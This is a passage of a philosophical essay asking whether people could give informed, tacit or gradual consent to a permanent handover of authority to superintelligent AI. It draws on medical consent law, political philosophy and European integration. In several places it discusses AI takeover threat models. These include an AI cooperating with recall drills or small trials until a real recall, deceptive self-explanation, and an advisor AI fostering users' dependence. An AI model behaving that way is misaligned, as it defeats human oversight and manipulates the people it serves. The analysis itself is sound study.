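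People could also practise taking back control, perhaps for one month every year, much as hospitals test their backup generators. This would maintain human skills and reveal many ordinary faults, but an AI that intended to keep power would have good reason to cooperate with every drill until the recall was real. If no safeguard could make a recall reliable against a superintelligence, people who believe self-rule is inalienable would have to oppose giving one that much power, even if everyone else alive wanted to.

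## Whether people can know enough to consent

If consent could authorise a handover, whether it came from a majority or from everyone, it would have to be informed. Doctors, judges and philosophers have spent decades working out what informed consent requires in medicine, where the choices are much easier to explain.

### What medicine requires

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in a Scottish hospital. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and there was a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk, because serious injury was unlikely and she thought women who were told would all ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby suffered brain damage.

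*Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, 2023) explains that British courts had long let respectable medical opinion settle what a doctor had to disclose, under the Bolam test. The Supreme Court changed this in Montgomery's case in 2015, holding that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of reasonable alternatives and of any "material" risk, meaning one that would probably matter to a reasonable patient or that the doctor should know would matter to this one. A press summary of the judgment (National Archives, 2015) adds that how much a risk matters cannot be judged from percentages alone, and that a doctor has to discuss the risk with the patient.

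The obstetrician withheld information because she expected informed patients to make the wrong choice. A developer who agreed with Bentham's Bulldog that people ignore good advice they dislike would have the same motive to withhold information. Under the Supreme Court's rule, if knowing something would likely lead people to refuse, that is a reason to tell them.

British doctors have to judge whether a patient can understand the relevant information, retain it, use it to decide, and communicate the decision. They presume that adults can do so unless an impairment prevents it. Most adults would pass this test for a handover. But the test assumes that useful information exists, which is much less certain for a handover than for a medical treatment.

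### What patients actually understand

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies that questioned people about trials they or their children had joined. The studies covered 135 groups, each with 8 to 1,789 people.

| What participants understood | Share |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
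| The possible risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Some participants would get a placebo | 53.3% |
| Chance would decide who got which treatment | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% of trial participants could name at least one risk, and understanding had not improved in 30 years. Some had probably understood and then forgotten, since researchers questioned one group about five years after its trial.

A smaller review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), found even less understanding. It covered 14 studies that used questionnaires instead of interviews, and concluded that only a small minority of people understood placebos, randomisation or risks. In one Argentine study, 51.4% of patients rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali, 85% of urban participants knew that taking part was voluntary,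 compared with 21% of rural ones.

About a quarter of participants in the larger review did not understand that they could leave, and this was the best-understood fact. Nobody could leave a permanent handover. If a quarter of the world's 5.8 billion adults got that wrong, about 1.4 billion people would be voting on something they thought they could undo. Years of public debate might teach people more than a consent form does. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to help trial participants understand, and found that longer discussions and better forms worked, while videos and other multimedia had no clear effect. But the people who run a drug trial can check participants' understanding because they know the right answers to their own questionnaire, and nobody yet knows the right answers about life under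 a superintelligence.

### Disclosure without full understanding

Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, argue that people can give valid consent without understanding everything they ought to be told. If they couldn't, much medical research would be going on without valid consent. Millum and Bromwich imagine a drug with several risks, of which the researcher knows only two. She tells a volunteer about both and warns him that there may be others. His consent seems valid. In a second case, she also knows about a third risk and hides it. Now his consent seems invalid, although he understands exactly what he understood in the first case. They conclude that the purpose of disclosure is mainly to stop the person asking for consent from controlling the decision by withholding information.

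On this account, a volunteer has to understand only that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. For a handover, the last of these would include AI having the final say over everything and humans being unable to take it back. A farmer who has no idea how a neural network works could understand that. This makes informed consent to a handover look more achievable than it does from the trial data.

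The duty to disclose would be much harder to meet. A company could publish its test results and its engineers' private doubts. But a superintelligence asking for authority on its own behalf might know millions of relevant things about what it would do, more than anyone could take in. It would have to choose which ones to mention, and a skilled choice of facts can steer a listener as effectively as a lie.

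Ignorance can also invalidate a person's consent but leave their refusal binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood the facts. His doctors may try to correct him, but current practice forbids them to operate by force, even though the same misunderstanding could have invalidated his consent. Similarly, a vote for a handover might authorise nothing if the voters were confused about it, but a vote against it would still be a refusal despite the same confusion.

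### Choices that change the person choosing

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that for some choices, no explanation could be good enough. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), she imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it, but that you have to become a vampire to understand why. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something that only experience can teach and also changes what you care about, as becoming a vampire would.

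Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015), she argues that people cannot rationally decide whether to have one by imagining what parenthood would be like for them, because they cannot know that in advance.

Suppose a voter tries to decide on a handover in the same way, by comparing her life under human government with her life under AI rule. Nobody has lived under AI rule, so she cannot reliably imagine it or say how much she would value it. Living under it might also change her values. She may care a great deal about self-rule now, but after twenty years of excellent AI government, elections might seem outdated to her. She therefore has to decide whether to go by her current values or the ones she would acquire, without knowing what the new ones would be. The usual method of weighing a risky choice multiplies the value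 of each outcome by its probability, so better probability estimates would not help her much while she cannot tell how good life under AI rule would be for her.

Surgeons meet a version of this problem. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon describe a patient, based on real cases, who had surgery for tongue cancer. The surgeons had explained how it would affect eating and speaking, and had answered every question. Six months later the patient agreed that the explanation had been accurate, but was unhappy in a way that was hard to put into words.

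The claim that people could not imagine life after a handover is only partly convincing. Billions of people have lived under rulers they could not remove, and a comfortable subject of an absolute monarch knows fairly well what it is like to have no say in government. Voters would mostly lack knowledge of what the AI would do, which is ordinary ignorance on a huge scale. Paul's argument also applies only to people who decide by asking what an experience would be like. Someone who rejects replacement because she wants humanity to continue does not need to imagine life after a handover.

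Her point about changing values is more troubling, because an AI with final authority could influence what people came to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people facing such choices weigh both their present values and their likely future ones, using evidence about how the experience has changed others. In a handover, this would give weight to approval that the AI itself had produced, so an AI would seem to deserve power just because it was very good at making people content.

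The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. A voter who cares about self-rule could reasonably think the same of a future self who had stopped caring about it.

### Learning from people who have done it

Most replies to Paul rely on other people's experience. The philosophers Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though none of them can describe what they saw. It would be sensible to look, even without knowing what looking is like. People thinking about emigrating or having children can likewise ask others who have done so.

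No one has lived under a superintelligence and can describe it, and there are no past handovers from which to calculate how often they go well. Even where such records exist, they can mislead. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives an example in which half of mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who does not know which group she will be in does not know her own odds. If one country handed itself over first, its citizens could report back, but people elsewhere would have to wonder whether those citizens were free to complain. Paul raises a similar doubt about the vampires, whose desires Dracula's bite may have twisted.

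People can also reason from similar experiences. Someone who has eaten red and green grapes can make a good guess about how a yellow one tastes, and people who have been patients in an AI-run hospital would know something about AI government. But those patients could have gone back to human doctors, so their experience would not show them what it is like to live under AI government with no way back.

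Villiger (2024) argues in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* that patients can consent to psychedelic therapy, a transformative treatment. A severely depressed patient cannot imagine the experience in advance, but she knows she wants to escape her present condition, and trials have measured outcomes for similar patients. In one pooled analysis, 57% responded to the treatment and 45% went into remission. Reviews of side effects have found no serious long-term harm from the drugs. People who think human rule is heading for catastrophe could similarly argue for a handover on the grounds that humanity has less to lose by trying something unknown.

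Villiger is more cautious about using the drugs to help people stop smoking. Most smokers do not find their lives unbearable, so he thinks they should try treatments with more predictable effects first. Advocates and opponents of a handover disagree about whether humanity is more like the depressed patient or the smoker. Villiger also concedes that people who joined the early psychedelic trials probably lacked the evidence that makes informed consent possible now. Millum and Bromwich could reply that those volunteers' consent was valid anyway, provided the researchers hid nothing from them. But an early drug trial is small, and researchers can stop it if patients get worse, whereas a worldwide handover would involve everyone the first time it was tried.

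Paul's solution is to base the choice on the wish for discovery. You may not know whether you will like being a parent, but you can know that you want to find out who you would become. An adventurous voter could rationally choose a handover for this reason. But it would be a poor reason to bind a neighbour who isn't curious, much as it seems wrong to have a child merely to find out what parenthood is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a wish for discovery also does not help someone choose between two transformations. Refusing a handover might bring new experiences too, since nobody has lived alongside superintelligent machines while keeping authority over them.

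### Consenting to a risk

Perhaps voters could consent to a gamble without knowing how it would turn out, as people do when they have a general anaesthetic. Suppose that, compared with keeping human rule, a voter would gain *G* from a good handover and lose *L* from a bad one. If *p* is the probability of a good one, the gamble has a positive expected value for her when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*). She therefore needs to be more than 90% confident of a good handover if the loss would be nine times as large as the gain, and more than 99% confident if it would be 99 times as large.

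This helps only if she has a reasonable idea of *p*, *G* and *L*. If some experts tell her that *p* is 50% and others who are equally qualified tell her it is 99%, she can't tell from that whether to accept. If Paul is right, she may not know *G* or *L* either.

Consent to a risk of accident also doesn't cover deliberate harm. A patient who accepts a small chance of dying under anaesthetic has not given the anaesthetist permission to kill her on purpose. Many of the worst outcomes of a handover would be things the AI had decided to do. If people consented only to the risk of honest mistakes, someone would have to be able to tell a mistake from a betrayal and respond to it, and no human could do that after a handover. If they consented to whatever the AI decided, they would be giving it the unlimited authority that Hobbes wanted for kings.

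### Small trials

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested approaching big, irreversible decisions in small, reversible steps. For example, a couple unsure about marriage can live together first. Villiger notes that when a change happens gradually, as in ordinary psychotherapy, people can reconsider after each stage.

A city of volunteers might let an AI run its budget, schools and courts for five years and then vote on whether to keep it. The residents could then provide some of the missing testimony. People elsewhere would learn whether the schools got better and whether residents missed debating how to run them. If the residents voted to dismiss the AI, people would also learn whether it left without trouble.

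The results might not apply to the rest of the world, because volunteers would probably like AI more than most people do. Villiger also warns that treatments can look safer in small, closely supervised trials than they are in wider use. In any test before a handover, as in a recall drill, an AI might behave well only because people could still dismiss it. People can therefore learn a good deal about delegation from a trial, but the trial lacks the permanence that makes a handover different.

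### Citizens' assemblies

Another remedy is to give a representative group of people the time and help they need to understand the question. Revel and Pénigaud explain that in a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, let them learn about an issue and discuss it in small groups, and then survey them again.

The first national deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in 1994. *Considered Opinions* (2002), by Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell, reports the results. About 300 people from across Britain received balanced briefing materials, talked in groups, and questioned experts and politicians over a weekend. Afterwards they knew more about the subject, and the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%. The study cannot show whether the reading, the discussion or the expert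 answers changed people's minds, but it is still good evidence that ordinary people can learn about a complicated policy and revise strong opinions.

Crime is a much easier subject, however, because Britain had decades of statistics on prisons and the participants could question people who had worked in them. An assembly considering a handover would hear mostly forecasts.

An assembly's members also could not consent for anyone else. Revel and Pénigaud point out that a deliberative poll describes what the public would think if it were better informed, which makes it a form of hypothetical consent. An assembly could inform a vote instead of replacing it. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens spent several weekends studying abortion before recommending a change to the constitution, and in 2018 voters approved a change by about two to one in a national referendum. Voters who had not studied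 the question could consider the conclusions of people like them who had.

### When only the AI can explain

The AI itself might be the best available expert on the hardest questions, such as how a superintelligence would behave in fifty years. People would then need its explanation to consent, and they would need to know it was honest to rely on that explanation. But its honesty is one of the main things they would want explained, and a deceptive AI could give the same reassuring answer as an honest one.

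Patients also depend on experts, but they can get a second opinion from a doctor with no stake in the first one's advice, and can find out how earlier patients fared. People could get second opinions on a handover from AIs built by other companies, and have those AIs criticise one another's explanations in public. This would catch many errors. It would help less if similar training had taught the AIs the same mistakes, or if all of them stood to gain authority.

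People can also check some claims without trusting whoever makes them. A separate program can verify every step of an AI's mathematical proof, and people can compare its forecast of next year's harvests with the actual results. The claims that matter most to a handover are harder to check, because no one has yet proved mathematically that an AI will keep a promise to respect people's wishes, and a long record of accurate harvest forecasts is little evidence of loyalty.

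*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Models that packed more factual claims into their answers tended to be more persuasive. The training and instructions that increased persuasion most also made those claims less accurate. This is worrying for consent because a voter who has just heard many factual claims may feel well informed, as the Argentine patients did. Newer models may be more accurate, but a developer who wanted voters to consent would still have a reason to train for persuasion.

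People can also fail to get accurate information from a model that is able to provide it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Some users left out important details, and others missed correct suggestions from the model. The models were already old when the study appeared, and better ones might ask more questions. Even so, testing a model's answers is a poor substitute for testing what people have learned from it.

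AI could still make consent much better informed. In a Canadian study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska review, 10% of trial participants admitted they had been afraid to ask questions. An AI could answer the same question twenty times, in the voter's own language, at any hour. Independent examiners could then test whether voters understood the main facts, including those that counted against a handover.

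Relying on AI for explanations matters less when people can change their minds. A patient who only half understands her doctor's explanation can still see whether the treatment works, and find another doctor if it does not. While people were only delegating to an AI, they could judge its explanations the same way. In a permanent handover, they would have to accept the most important explanation before they could test it.

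## Whether silence or gradual adoption counts as consent

Perhaps nobody will ask the world's people to approve a handover. People may let AI do a little more each year until humans no longer have the final say, and someone could then argue that everyone had agreed by going along with it. Political philosophers have debated this kind of consent for more than three centuries, because most citizens have never expressly agreed to obey their governments either.

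### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

Locke thought government needed each person's consent, and in the *Second Treatise* he argued that this consent could be tacit. He says that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory thereby agrees to obey its laws for as long as they do so. Owning land counts, as does taking a room for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway", and in the end so does merely being in the country.

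Tacit consent, as Locke describes it, is much too weak to support a permanent handover to AI. Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government even by travelling on its highways. An advocate of handover could argue that a woman who lets AI systems manage her savings and diagnose her illnesses has accepted their authority in the same way. But Locke says that a landowner who has given only tacit consent is free again once he sells his land, and may then join another commonwealth or help found one in an empty part of the world. Living quietly under a country's laws never makes anyone a permanent member of it, because that takes an express promise. Locke also denies that a father's promise can bind his son. So even if using AI counted as tacit consent, it would bind only the people who used it, and only until they stopped.

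The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, doubted that staying in a country shows consent. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving. Hume compares him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Staying aboard does not show that the man accepts the captain's authority. A child born into a society that already depended on AI for its food and medicine would be in much the same position.

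Hume also objects that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice. Most people believe they owe obedience to their government from birth, so it would be absurd to infer from their obedience that they chose it. The same objection applies to anyone who goes along with AI because they think a handover is inevitable.

Hume says the truest tacit consent is that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. Someone who read the charter of an AI-run city before moving there would consent in a similar way. But most people would come under AI government the way Hume says people come under a new dynasty. They obey at first out of fear and necessity, and eventually come to regard the usurper's family as their lawful rulers. They then accept its rule, but only because they think it already has a right to govern.

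### Simmons's conditions

Silence sometimes counts as consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a company chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the members have agreed to come on Tuesday. Simmons gives five conditions for silence to count as consent. Everyday use of AI doesn't meet most of these conditions for consent to a handover.

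People can't consent to a handover unless they know they are being asked. A man who uses a chatbot to draft a letter may have accepted the company's terms on payment and privacy, but nobody has asked him whether AI should have final authority over humanity.

Silence can count as consent only if people also have a time to object and know how to do so, and no office collects objections to a handover. A customer can cancel her subscription to an AI service, but the company won't know whether she left because of the price or because she opposes AI rule.

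For silence to count as consent, people must know when it will be too late to object. Board members can see when the chairman is about to close a meeting, but gradual adoption has no obvious last moment for objections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle losses of control might go unnoticed until humans have already ceded authority.

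Silence can count as consent only if objecting is reasonably easy. Simmons imagines a board whose members can object only by performing a perfect back handspring. It is easier to avoid a chatbot than the AI that a bank, an employer or a tax office uses, and people may not know which decisions that AI made.

Finally, refusing must not bring extreme harm to the person who refuses. If the chairman asks objectors to cut off an arm, the board's silence doesn't show consent. Simmons says the same when objecting means resigning and losing company benefits, but not when a member merely fears missing a lift to the station. At present, many people who avoid AI lose only some convenience, but that could change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. A translator who refused to use AI might then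 lose her clients to colleagues who did, a harm much closer to losing a job than to missing a lift.

Simmons thinks Locke confused consent with other things that can create a duty. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions, even though she never agreed to, because refusing would be unfair to the other players. People who benefit from an AI-run hospital may similarly owe it fees and have to follow its rules. But an umpire has no authority over the players after the game, and it is hard to see how fairness could give a hospital's AI the final say over its patients' country.

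### People who want to stay

Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, defends the older view that people consent to a state's authority by living there. At a port in Barbados, he saw a sign saying that anyone who entered the terminal consented to a search. Although he went in to see the town rather than to agree to a search, he plainly had agreed to one. Puryear adds that people can consent without realising it if they should have known, as a diner should know that restaurants charge for food.

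Puryear answers Hume with Locke's story of a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. He cannot leave, but he stays willingly because he wants to be there. According to Puryear, most Americans likewise want to live in the United States, so the difficulty of leaving does not make their staying involuntary. He would say that only the small minority who want to leave and cannot are like the man on Hume's ship.

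This reply is strong, and it could apply to many people who use AI. Someone who loves her AI doctor uses it willingly even if the last human doctor in town has retired. But the travellers in Barbados had a sign at the terminal, and AI users have no such notice. Travellers also know that every country has laws, whereas AI experts disagree about whether everyday use of AI will lead to a handover, so users can hardly be blamed for not realising that they were consenting to one.

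AI companies could add a clause to their terms of service that treats using AI as consent to the handover. Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, considers whether states could change their institutions so that people really did consent. He rejects the most obvious reform, telling people to consent or leave, because it is coercive. Telling people to consent or stop using AI would be milder while life without AI was still practical, but it would become coercive once they needed AI to earn a living or see a doctor.

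Puryear makes an exception for people who want to stay only because of extreme manipulation, such as brainwashing. In his view, manipulation takes away a person's freedom when it bypasses her reasoning and leaves her unresponsive to good reasons for leaving. He thinks ordinary patriotic schooling falls well short of this. An AI that advised someone every day for years could have far more influence than a school, even if it never lied.

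*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a 2026 paper by Adam Oberman, models an AI that can only give advice, which the user is always free to ignore. The more she uses it, the more of her behaviour follows its advice. If training rewards the AI for her approval in each round, and the AI gives enough weight to future rounds, its best strategy is to make her more reliant on it. In one worked example, this strategy is never optimal in sessions of fifteen rounds but is in sessions of sixteen. A safety test that used only short conversations would therefore miss the problem. Oberman also shows that wiping the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive.

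Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, simulated people who take recommendations from truthful, non-coercive AI systems. People's values could change drastically even when the AI's influence on them was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. These simulations and mathematical models don't show how often real people change in this way, but they are a good reason not to treat someone's freedom to ignore an AI as proof that she freely chose to depend on it.

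Dependence does not always undermine consent, though. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) distinguishes sensible delegation from "preference inversion", in which a person prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it unaided, and denies or discounts the loss. A driver who knows he can no longer read a map and doesn't mind has made a reasonable trade. If he wrongly insists that he could still find his way without help, his satisfaction is much weaker evidence that he has accepted the loss.

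Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke as holding a more modest version of tacit consent, in which we may reasonably presume that people have consented unless there is evidence that they have not. On this reading, we cannot presume that a nurse who uses AI at work every day but campaigns against AI rule at the weekend has consented to it.

### How a handover could happen gradually

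A handover can happen without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how small improvements in AI could remove human control without any AI seizing power. People influence governments and companies partly through votes and purchases, and partly because these institutions need them. A government that relies on workers for taxes and on soldiers for defence has to keep them reasonably content. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.

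Kokotajlo's hospital could return to human doctors within a week because it had kept them. Suppose instead that a hospital starts by letting an AI read X-rays, because the AI misses fewer tumours. Nearby hospitals do the same to keep their patients. Radiologists soon have little work, so students stop training in radiology, and the remaining radiologists can no longer win better terms by threatening to strike. Twenty years later, going back would mean training a new generation of doctors for a decade while patients died of tumours that the AI would have caught. Each decision was sensible given the ones before it, but the hospital can no longer realistically reverse them.

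*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts a similar process in government. Human deliberation seems slow and expensive compared with AI decision-making, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. Officials and citizens then get less practice at deliberating, and eventually they can no longer contest what the AI decides.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people could lose their autonomy in this way even to an AI that acted in their best interests, because once an AI decides better than they do, deciding for themselves only gets them worse results. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot look after their own interests. The comparison is apt, but gradual adoption would give people no hearing, whereas a court normally has to approve a conservatorship after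 a hearing at which the person concerned can oppose it.

Competition makes it even harder to infer consent from adoption. Suppose ten shipping companies would all prefer that none of them let AI run the business. But each would gain an advantage by adopting AI first, and each would rather adopt it than be the only one without it. All ten will adopt it, and all ten will think the result is worse than where they began. Each company chose freely enough, but its choice does not show that it wanted the result.

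Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Their account includes the feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out the feedback that could slow or reverse it, such as protests and political movements. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

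If Jedlička is right, a slow slide into AI rule is less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Silence would also be more informative, because if people often resist the uses of AI they dislike, the fact that they don't resist a particular use is some evidence that they accept it. But protests would then be evidence of refusal, and an advocate of handover who counted silence as consent would have to count them too. Jedlička also points out that expectations can be self-fulfilling, as when a bank fails because customers who expect it to fail withdraw their money. People who hear that a handover is bound to happen may not bother to object, which would make it more likely.

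### Ostrogorski's paradox

Voting on every step would avoid the problem of interpreting silence, but it would not guarantee that people agreed to the result. Suppose five people hold separate majority votes on whether to give AI the final say over the courts, the budget and the army. Dina wants AI to run only the courts, Emil only the budget and Farah only the army. Goran and Hana want all three. Each proposal passes three to two, even though only Goran and Hana wanted AI to control all three.

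| Voter | Courts | Budget | Army | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Yes | No | No | No |
| Emil | No | Yes | No | No |
| Farah | No | No | Yes | No |
| Goran | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Result** | **Passes 3–2** | **Passes 3–2** | **Passes 3–2** | **Fails 2–3** |

Each of the three steps passes, although a majority would have rejected all three together. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described this in 1976 and called it Ostrogorski's paradox. Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties, had objected that they make voters accept or reject a whole bundle of policies at once.

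The example assumes that people judge the package by whether they like most of its parts. If Dina wanted AI courts badly enough, she might accept the rest to get them. Courts, budgets and armies depend on one another, as Hobbes saw, so people who have given up all three may be unable to take back any of them. The permanence comes from giving up all three together, which nobody voted on. Nine of the fifteen answers in the table are yes, which would be a good defence of the separate votes if the questions were about a library, a park and a swimming pool, since each could be built or closed without the others.

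Dividing a handover into more steps makes the paradox worse. With three steps, just under three quarters of voters could oppose the package even though every step passed. With 101 steps, about 99% could oppose the package if each opponent liked 50 of the steps and their support was spread evenly across the steps. A government that wanted a handover would therefore have a reason to divide it into as many votes as possible.

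If every step toward a handover needed three quarters of the vote, the steps could not all pass while half the voters opposed most of them. Even if the other half supported every step, average support would be below 75%, so at least one step would fail. Passing every step still would not show that voters accepted the handover's permanence, which they would have to be asked about separately.

### Trust built through experience

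The best argument for gradual consent is that people often learn whom to trust by working with them. If they first let AI run a few services, then a few more, their later decisions would be much better informed than their first.

European integration is probably the most successful example of sovereign countries giving up authority in this way. In 1951, six countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Over the next half century, a growing number of countries shared control of trade, farming and competition policy, and many of them gave up their own currencies. For the first few decades, most voters paid little attention. In 1970, the political scientists Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold called the public's attitude a "permissive consensus": people were broadly favourable or indifferent, and let their leaders proceed.

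Voters' silence about European integration did not prove that they consented to it. When governments began to ask them more often, they sometimes said no. In 1992, Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. They approved it the next year, after Denmark had won exemptions from several parts of it, including the single currency. French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution in 2005, by 55% and 62%. The Lisbon Treaty of 2007 kept much of its content, and the French and Dutch parliaments approved it without another referendum. Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, then approved it in a second referendum in 2009.

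The Danish case is encouraging, because the refusal changed what people were agreeing to. The French and Dutch cases are a warning that leaders who have already taken many steps may try to get around a refusal. Earlier acceptance was also a poor guide to how people would vote on later steps, and accepting a shared steel policy did not amount to agreeing to share a currency.

Article 50 of the Lisbon Treaty also gave members an explicit right to leave. A country that gives notice is out after two years even if the others refuse to agree terms, unless everyone, including the departing country, agrees to extend the deadline. Britain joined in 1973, and two thirds of its voters chose to stay in 1975. In 2016, 52% voted to leave, and Britain left in 2020. Leaving was slow and expensive, but it was possible after 47 years because Britain still had its own army, courts, tax office and currency.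 Countries that adopted the euro would find leaving harder because they would also have to create a new currency. The right to leave makes it more reasonable to treat the other members' staying as acceptance, at least where people know about the right and could bear the consequences of using it.

European integration is much better evidence for gradual consent to delegation than for gradual consent to a permanent handover. Member states kept votes in the institutions they gave authority to, and no step ended their power to leave.

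### What would make the steps add up to consent

For a series of steps to amount to consent, people would have to know from the start where it might lead. Someone who votes for AI to run the courts should know that the budget and the army may come next, and how much harder each transfer would make it to undo the others. Each step would also have to meet Simmons's conditions, which in practice means a definite question, a known deadline, and a way for people to refuse without losing their jobs or medical care.

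A refusal would have to count as well. If officials could repeat a question every year until people said yes, and then never ask it again, they could eventually get approval for almost anything. One remedy would be to make officials wait several years before repeating a rejected question. Another would be to ask people at regular intervals whether they wanted to reverse a step they had approved. This would also give a say to people who had been too young to vote on the first steps.

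Those votes would mean little unless people still had what Sienicki and Sienicki call replacement options. The hospital in the earlier example would need to keep training radiologists even though its AI read X-rays better than they did. That would cost money every year and might look wasteful, so people would have to agree to pay for it before the savings from dismissing the doctors became too tempting.

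People would need to vote separately on the step that ended their power to reverse the others, and the question would have to cover the whole arrangement. Asking whether AI should also run the army would not be enough if the effect was to give it permanent authority over everything. Years of living with AI courts and AI budgets would help people decide, but having accepted those would not commit anyone to voting yes. If nobody could tell which step was the last reversible one, the vote would have to come early, while people were still confident that they could turn back.

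## Whether dissenters could keep a society of their own

However carefully people prepared a vote on that last step, some would still refuse. They would not have to stop everyone else if they could leave and go on governing themselves in an enclave, a protected territory. This would give them a place outside the agreement, as Rousseau's refusers had. If everyone who refuses can leave without losing anything they have a right to, then everyone who stays has agreed, and the handover satisfies the unanimity rule without anybody using a veto.

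### Nozick's framework and Hirschman's exit

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick imagines people settling their disagreements by leaving. In his thought experiment, you could create any society you liked and fill it with anyone you could imagine, but they could all leave and create societies of their own in the same way. If you made yourself king and gave everyone else the work, they would leave. A society lasts only if none of its members can imagine another they would rather live in.

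Nozick thinks the nearest real equivalent is a framework of many communities, which people can join if the members accept them and leave whenever they like. A community can be communist or strictly religious. The framework excludes only utopians who would force everyone into the same kind of community. It could accommodate someone who wants an AI to govern a city of volunteers, but not someone who wants it to have final authority over the whole planet.

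Nozick admits that real communities harm their neighbours, and that some would try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He therefore has a central authority settle disputes between communities and protect each person's right to leave.

Leaving can also hurt the people who stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argues that people in a declining organisation can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). He observed that Nigeria's railways did not improve when they lost customers to lorries, because the state covered the losses and the customers who would have complained loudest had already left. An enclave might similarly draw away the people most worried about AI, and the society they left would lose its best critics.

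Hirschman later wrote about East Germany, from which about 2.7 million people left for the West between 1949 and 1961. He thought this weakened the opposition at home. But in 1989, when thousands escaped through Hungary, their departure helped bring those who remained onto the streets in protest. East Germany's rulers could not ignore either group because they needed workers and soldiers, but an AI that needed neither workers nor soldiers might welcome its critics' departure.

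### What a real opt-out needs

Dissenters would need enough good land. If a tenth of the world's people refused, their proportional share of its habitable land would be about 10 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of the United States. Other people would already be living on that land, and moving them could be terrible. When Britain divided India in 1947, about 15 million people moved, and estimates of the deaths range from 200,000 to two million.

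The dissenters should not necessarily be the ones to move. A commenter on *On eating the Sun*, a post about taking the Sun apart to build computers, expects that under any roughly democratic system most people would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies. If so, it would be fairer for the people who want AI rule to go somewhere else, since they are the ones asking for the change.

Wherever they lived, the dissenters would need control of their own laws, schools, borders and use of AI. They would also need some defence against a much stronger neighbour. People would have to be free to move in both directions, because some of the dissenters' children would want to join the AI-run society and some people born under the AI would want to leave it. This freedom would go a long way towards answering Paine's objection that one generation has no right to bind the next, since each new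 generation could choose for itself. But the enclave would need room for newcomers as well as for its own children. The Amish population of North America doubles about every 20 years, and at that rate an enclave of one million would have 32 million people after a century.

Leaving always means giving something up, and a woman who stays because her parents are too old to travel has not thereby agreed to be ruled by an AI. Emigrants might also lose access to extraordinary medicine. The AI-run society would not owe them everything it invented, just as Switzerland does not owe hospital care to citizens who move to Peru. But if it could supply a cancer drug for pennies and withheld it to discourage people from leaving, it would be penalising refusal, and the consent of those who stayed would count for much less.

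### The Amish, North Sentinel and the Black Hills

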